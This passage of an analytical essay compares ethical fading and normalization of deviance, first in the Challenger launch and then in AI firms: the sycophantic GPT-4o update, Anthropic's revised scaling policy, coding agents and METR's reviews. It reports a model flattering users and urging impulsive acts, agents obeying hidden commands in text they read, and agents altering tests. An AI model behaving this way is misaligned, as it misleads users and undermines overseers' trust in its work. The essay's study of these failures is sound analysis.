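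In Vaughan's account, the same habits governed the last teleconference. NASA's culture required numbers, and Boisjoly had to admit that he could not quantify his concern. The engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, and NASA managers found errors in them that contradicted the case for delay. During the break, nobody at the other sites knew that Thiokol's engineers were still objecting, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites expected the launch to be called off. The engineers saw a danger that their managers discounted, but Vaughan reports that all but one of them left the call expecting more damage to the boosters, not a catastrophe.

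### Misconduct or mistake

Vaughan had set out to study an organization that had broken rules, and the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers", she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'*, published for the fortieth anniversary. In the National Archives she read an exchange between a commission member and a NASA manager, and realized that the commission had not understood the language NASA's staff used. She then drew on more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She concluded that the managers had kept to NASA's rules even where the commission had accused them of breaking them, and that the launch was a mistake.

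She rejected the view she calls the "amoral calculator" model, which is close to a knowing trade-off in the terms of this literature. She found no evidence that anyone at NASA intended harm or knowingly violated an ethical standard. She also points out in *System Effects* that NASA always stopped flying to fix problems it recognized as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Managers willing to risk the crew's lives to keep to the schedule would have been tempted to fly with those faults too.

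This is a strong argument against callousness, but it doesn't rule out smaller trade-offs. Vaughan herself writes that concern about cost and schedule kept the booster group from halting flights for lengthy tests, despite its growing doubts. Some people had more than doubts. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, told colleagues in late 1985 that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." He recognized the risk and complained to McDonald about delays to the work on the seals, but his view that shipments should stop apparently never reached anyone who could act on it.

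Later events supported Vaughan's emphasis on the organization. The managers responsible for the Challenger decision moved to other posts or retired early. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard it as acceptable in much the same way. Vaughan, who joined the staff of the investigation, found the same gradual slide among different people. She told Columbia Magazine that at a NASA lunch after the report came out, a woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again." The repetition would be surprising if the fault had lain mainly with a few individuals in 1986.

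### Was there a moral issue to lose sight of?

Both theories rely on the slippery slope, and Feynman's remark about Russian roulette describes the reasoning that Tenbrunsel and Messick call "induction". The shuttle boosters' record is better evidence for the slippery slope than the discredited experiments with jars of money, but one case cannot establish how often organizations slide this way.

Bazerman and Tenbrunsel explain how a handful of managers changed their minds in half an hour, while Vaughan explains how an organization came, over nine years, to hold a belief that made the change easy. The two accounts are compatible, and *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020) comes close to combining them. It suggests that management practice at NASA and Thiokol had "altered the framework for decision making" well before the final night, which led both organizations to accept risks they had once thought unacceptable.

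The two explanations conflict on whether the people who approved the launch lost sight of a moral issue. Ethical fading requires that they did, whereas normalization of deviance requires only that they mistakenly believed the joint was safe enough. An engineer with that belief can care about the astronauts, think about their safety every day and still approve the launch. Reminding him that lives are at stake would change little, because he would answer that he had already taken them into account.

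The distinction would weaken if the engineers believed the joint was safe partly because they wanted to keep flying. Vaughan leaves this possibility open. She writes that production pressure affected engineers and managers at a "prerational level", before they consciously weighed anything. This resembles the role of motivation in self-deception. But the documents she studied record official reasoning, so they can't show how much a wish to stay on schedule shaped any one person's reading of the data.

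Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's remedy would therefore be to change what the decision is called, whereas Vaughan would change what counts as evidence. She suggests that strict quantitative standards make sense when engineers argue for a launch, but that in unprecedented conditions NASA should also have accepted the observations and intuitions of the people closest to the hardware when they argued against one. That rule would have helped Boisjoly, who had photographs of soot but no numbers, whether or not anyone in the room was thinking about ethics.

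Codreanu proposes a single sequence linking the two concepts. In her 2026 article, ethical fading is the "root condition", moral disengagement deepens and sustains it, and normalized deviance results once both have become chronic. The proposal is conceptual and rests on a review of 42 sources, sorted by a single reviewer, with no new data. Codreanu says the framework still needs empirical validation.

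Vaughan's evidence does not require fading to come before normalization. The booster engineers began each round by recognizing an increased risk, and they normalized it through analysis and review, with no sign that they had first stopped noticing the ethical issues. Codreanu's own definitions also fit poorly with the order she proposes. She describes fading as an absence of awareness, but says normalization begins with an awareness of wrongdoing that habit wears away. If people must already be unaware before normalization can start, it is hard to see where that initial awareness comes from. The reverse order fits Challenger at least as well. By January 1986 NASA had officially accepted O-ring damage many times, and a manager who had learned to treat it as routine would have found it easier to see one more cold launch as a matter for management.

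## What is known about decisions in AI companies and product teams

Outsiders can usually learn how an AI company reached a decision only from the company's own account, journalists' interviews and what employees write publicly. Most writers who apply ethical fading and related ideas to AI have therefore argued by analogy. Investigators of the Challenger launch, by contrast, had testimony and a large archive of internal documents.

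### Arguments by analogy

*AI virtues* (Hagendorff, 2020) was an early paper to connect ethical fading with AI development. Hagendorff cites Tenbrunsel and Messick, and argues that people under economic pressure can recast choices with a clear ethical side as "pure business decisions". In his view, besides lists of principles, people who build AI need the self-knowledge to spot their own biases and the courage to object when a manager wants to rush a risky product to market. He offers no data on AI companies. His evidence comes from general psychology and includes papers by Gino, whose research has since come into serious doubt.

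Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education programme at the University of Texas, attributes the race to build advanced AI to incentives that sometimes overwhelm moral constraints. It cites a senior employee at an AI start-up who saw a 50% chance that AI would end life as we know it. Asked how he could keep building it, he said that "in the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car". If he meant it, he was describing a knowing trade-off, because he named both the harm and what he got in return.

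The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's normalization of deviance to AI agents in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes. Language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden commands in the text they read. Companies still let these models take consequential actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies become less careful or drop human oversight because "it worked last time".

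NASA's managers reasoned the same way about the shuttle, but the boosters they recovered had visible burns. An agent that no one has attacked has no damage to inspect, so a company may be complacent without ever having received a warning. Rehberger's argument is also about misplaced confidence in a technology, and people can have that confidence even when they think carefully about ethics.

### Telling fading from its rivals

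A company's records could help distinguish ethical fading from other explanations. The table lists what each explanation predicts will happen before the decision and when someone points out the harm.

| Explanation | Discussion before the decision | Response when someone raises the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical fading | Nobody mentions the harm as a reason for or against | People recognize a moral issue they had not considered |
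| Knowing trade-off | People mention the harm and accept it for some benefit | They say they had already weighed it |
| A race no firm can leave alone | People mention the harm and argue that rivals would go ahead anyway | They say they would stop if their rivals did |
| Moral justification | People mention the harm and argue that it is excusable or someone else's fault | They defend the decision as right |
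| Honest disagreement | People give different estimates of the risk | They dispute its size and change their minds if the evidence changes |

People's response to a harm is usually more informative than their earlier silence about it. Employees may leave a harm out of the minutes because a lawyer advised them to, or because the subject is taboo, as safety reportedly was at Ford. The response can mislead too, because executives can feign surprise. More than one explanation can be true, because most decisions involve several people, who may have different reasons.

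### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model update, one that tended to flatter and agree with users. The update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The company considered holding the update back because of these subjective impressions, but launched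 it because the trial users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in trials were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if the Slack discussion took place outside formal testing, but some employees had evidently identified the problem before release.

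OpenAI's account fits ethical fading. The people who noticed the flattery may still have missed its moral importance. OpenAI describes a choice between good measurements and subjective impressions, and does not mention anyone arguing before the launch that the model might hurt a vulnerable person. A phrase such as "felt off" can hide a harm much as a euphemism does, even unintentionally. OpenAI also wrote that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus". After the release, it recognized the problem within a weekend.

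OpenAI's decision fits an honest mistake about the evidence equally well. Managers who cared a great deal about users could have trusted the trial users' preferences over a few testers' unease. Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI's "biggest miss" was to let automated tests and user trials overrule its testers. NASA's managers had similarly overruled Boisjoly's unquantified concern.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology around 2020 and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her account shows that some people at OpenAI knew of the danger years before the April update, but not that those who approved the update had it in mind.

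OpenAI's later decisions look more like knowing trade-offs. After withdrawing HH, it restored a version from March that Sam Altman, its chief executive, also considered too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. By then OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company says it aims for "healthy engagement", and Altman said it had mitigated the serious mental health problems.

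### Anthropic's change of commitments

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, narrowed this commitment. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new condition, under which Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

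Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Governments had also moved slowly on safety. Finally, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It promised instead to publish safety goals, grade its progress towards them and report regularly on the risks from its models.

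The employee who led the rewrite gave a more personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably do little good, because some companies not far behind would treat it as an opportunity. The employee also wrote that the policy had always allowed for revision, but that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

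But Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years, and that all of them "succumb to the incentives". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the dispute continued into October. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of criticisms of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended it as necessary flexibility and pointed to safety measures that had cost the company money, such as its strong safeguards against biological misuse.

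Ethical fading explains this decision poorly because the discussion was mainly about catastrophic risk. The stated reasons are consistent with a race that no firm can leave on its own and with honest disagreement about what a pause would achieve. The employee who led the rewriting also openly accepted a trade-off, wanting the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain". Outsiders cannot rule out moral justification, because a sincere argument about rivals can use the same words as a convenient excuse.

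The same employee's account gives some evidence of a motive for self-deception. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. The employee felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though they did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Someone who notices this pressure has not fully deceived themselves, but colleagues might yield to it without noticing.

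The new policy reduces that pressure by lowering the penalty for bad news. It may also give a company that wants to keep going a new motive to believe that its lead is not significant.

Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy that took effect between April and May 2026, each with a marked-up copy showing the changes. Publishing the changes makes it harder for a commitment to weaken unnoticed, but a reader who compares each version only with the one before it could miss a gradual change. Following Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's advice to look at several years of data at once would mean comparing the latest version with the 2023 original.

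### Open talk of catastrophe

Staff at AI companies openly discuss disaster, which is the strongest evidence against ethical fading there. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, joined more than 350 executives and engineers in signing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. An Anthropic employee who works on making its models more capable wrote in an online discussion that this work reduces the risk of extinction on balance, but put the chance that it is "a horrible mistake" and immensely harmful at around 25%.

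People who publish such estimates are aware of the moral stakes of their work. The Anthropic employee described a risk that they thought was worth taking. Critics can reply that the estimate is too low, or that nobody has the right to take that risk on everyone else's behalf, but these are objections to the employee's reasoning, not evidence that the employee overlooked the moral stakes.

Tenbrunsel and her colleagues could answer that fading happens mainly at the moment of decision. An engineer might write an essay about the risk of extinction and still think only about test scores at a release meeting the next day. Worrying about a large, abstract danger could even distract people from a smaller, more immediate one, such as a chatbot that agrees with a user's delusions. Both suggestions are plausible and untested. They also make the theory harder to refute, because it would then fit both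 silence about ethics and constant talk of it. Settling the matter would require records from the meetings themselves.

The Anthropic employee thought it reasonable to accuse people at the major AI companies of something like negligence or "willful ignorance", and suspected that this was the main moral failing of many of them. This failing resembles self-deception more than inattention. Another participant replied that most people in the industry had already heard the arguments about its dangers, so they could not claim to be unaware.

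### Product teams and coding agents

Most people who build AI products make decisions about smaller matters than extinction, such as whether a hiring tool treats applicants fairly. The evidence on these teams is thin, and much of it describes people who recognize the ethical problems in their work. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, report that developers often approached them at conferences to say they thought their own work was unethical, for example because it discriminated against minorities. Many asked whether they should risk their jobs over it. Developers who seek out ethics researchers are hardly typical. Strümke and colleagues add that companies face a similar dilemma, since a firm that slows down for ethical reasons can fall behind competitors that don't.

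For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners about bias. They described having to justify fairness in workplaces governed by deadlines, budgets and performance metrics. Practitioners who have to justify fairness are still aware of it, although their colleagues may no longer be. The interviews also suggest that early intentions to design responsibly weaken over time under vague policies and rapid development. This could be gradual ethical fading, or practitioners may stop raising concerns after repeatedly losing the same argument. Nine people's recollections cannot show which happened or how common either is.

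Coding agents, AI systems that write and change software with some independence, raise a newer version of the problem. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent asked to add a feature may also determine how long the software keeps users' data, whether it records personal details in its logs, and whether blind users can operate a new screen with a screen reader. The developer sees a finished block of code and approves it, possibly without anyone having made any of these choices deliberately.

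Cheong and colleagues reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and drew seven research questions from them. One is whether prolonged reliance on coding agents makes developers less able or less willing to recognize ethical issues. They name ethical fading as part of this concern and ask when developers stop noticing ethical choices, but they did not study developers or answer the question.

Researchers could test this fairly directly by giving developers code that stores personal data for too long, telling half of them that an agent wrote it, and counting how many object without prompting. Asking the others about data storage afterwards would show whether they had missed the issue or had noticed it and let it pass. If developers miss such choices, inattention may be a better explanation than self-deception, because a developer skimming 2,000 lines of code may have no motive to avoid the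 truth other than wanting to finish the review.

### Remedies that fit the mechanism

If people miss a harm because of how they describe a decision, a company can change the description. A release document might say "the model may encourage a user to stop taking medication" instead of "the tone feels off". A team could also write down how the decision affects other people before a rival's launch adds time pressure. A similar exercise reduced lying in the framing experiments.

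Plain wording does little if nobody is responsible for raising the harm, so a company could assign someone to do this at each release meeting. That person needs the power to delay a launch, because OpenAI's testers spoke up and the launch still went ahead. OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the metrics look good. Vaughan proposed something similar for NASA.

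For teams that use coding agents, Cheong and colleagues recommend five practices:

- deciding which choices an agent must refer to a human
- keeping each agent-written change small enough to review
- backing up written instructions to agents with checks
- watching for changes that agents make to tests
- recording who approved what

The records would also help researchers, who could see which issues people had discussed before they approved a change.

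None of this will stop people who understand the harm and accept it. Strümke and colleagues propose a binding professional code, like those in medicine, for developers who fear for their jobs. An engineer could then refuse unethical work without expecting a colleague to do it instead. A race between companies requires laws or agreements that bind all of them.

Outside review can help with both ethical fading and self-deception, because reviewers do not share the company's deadline and have less reason to want a particular answer. In an early example, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low.

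In October, METR published a review of a later report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions.

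Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued a month earlier that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR's agreement as proof that a model is safe, but its reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR had far more access to private data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which again accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low. The review also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.
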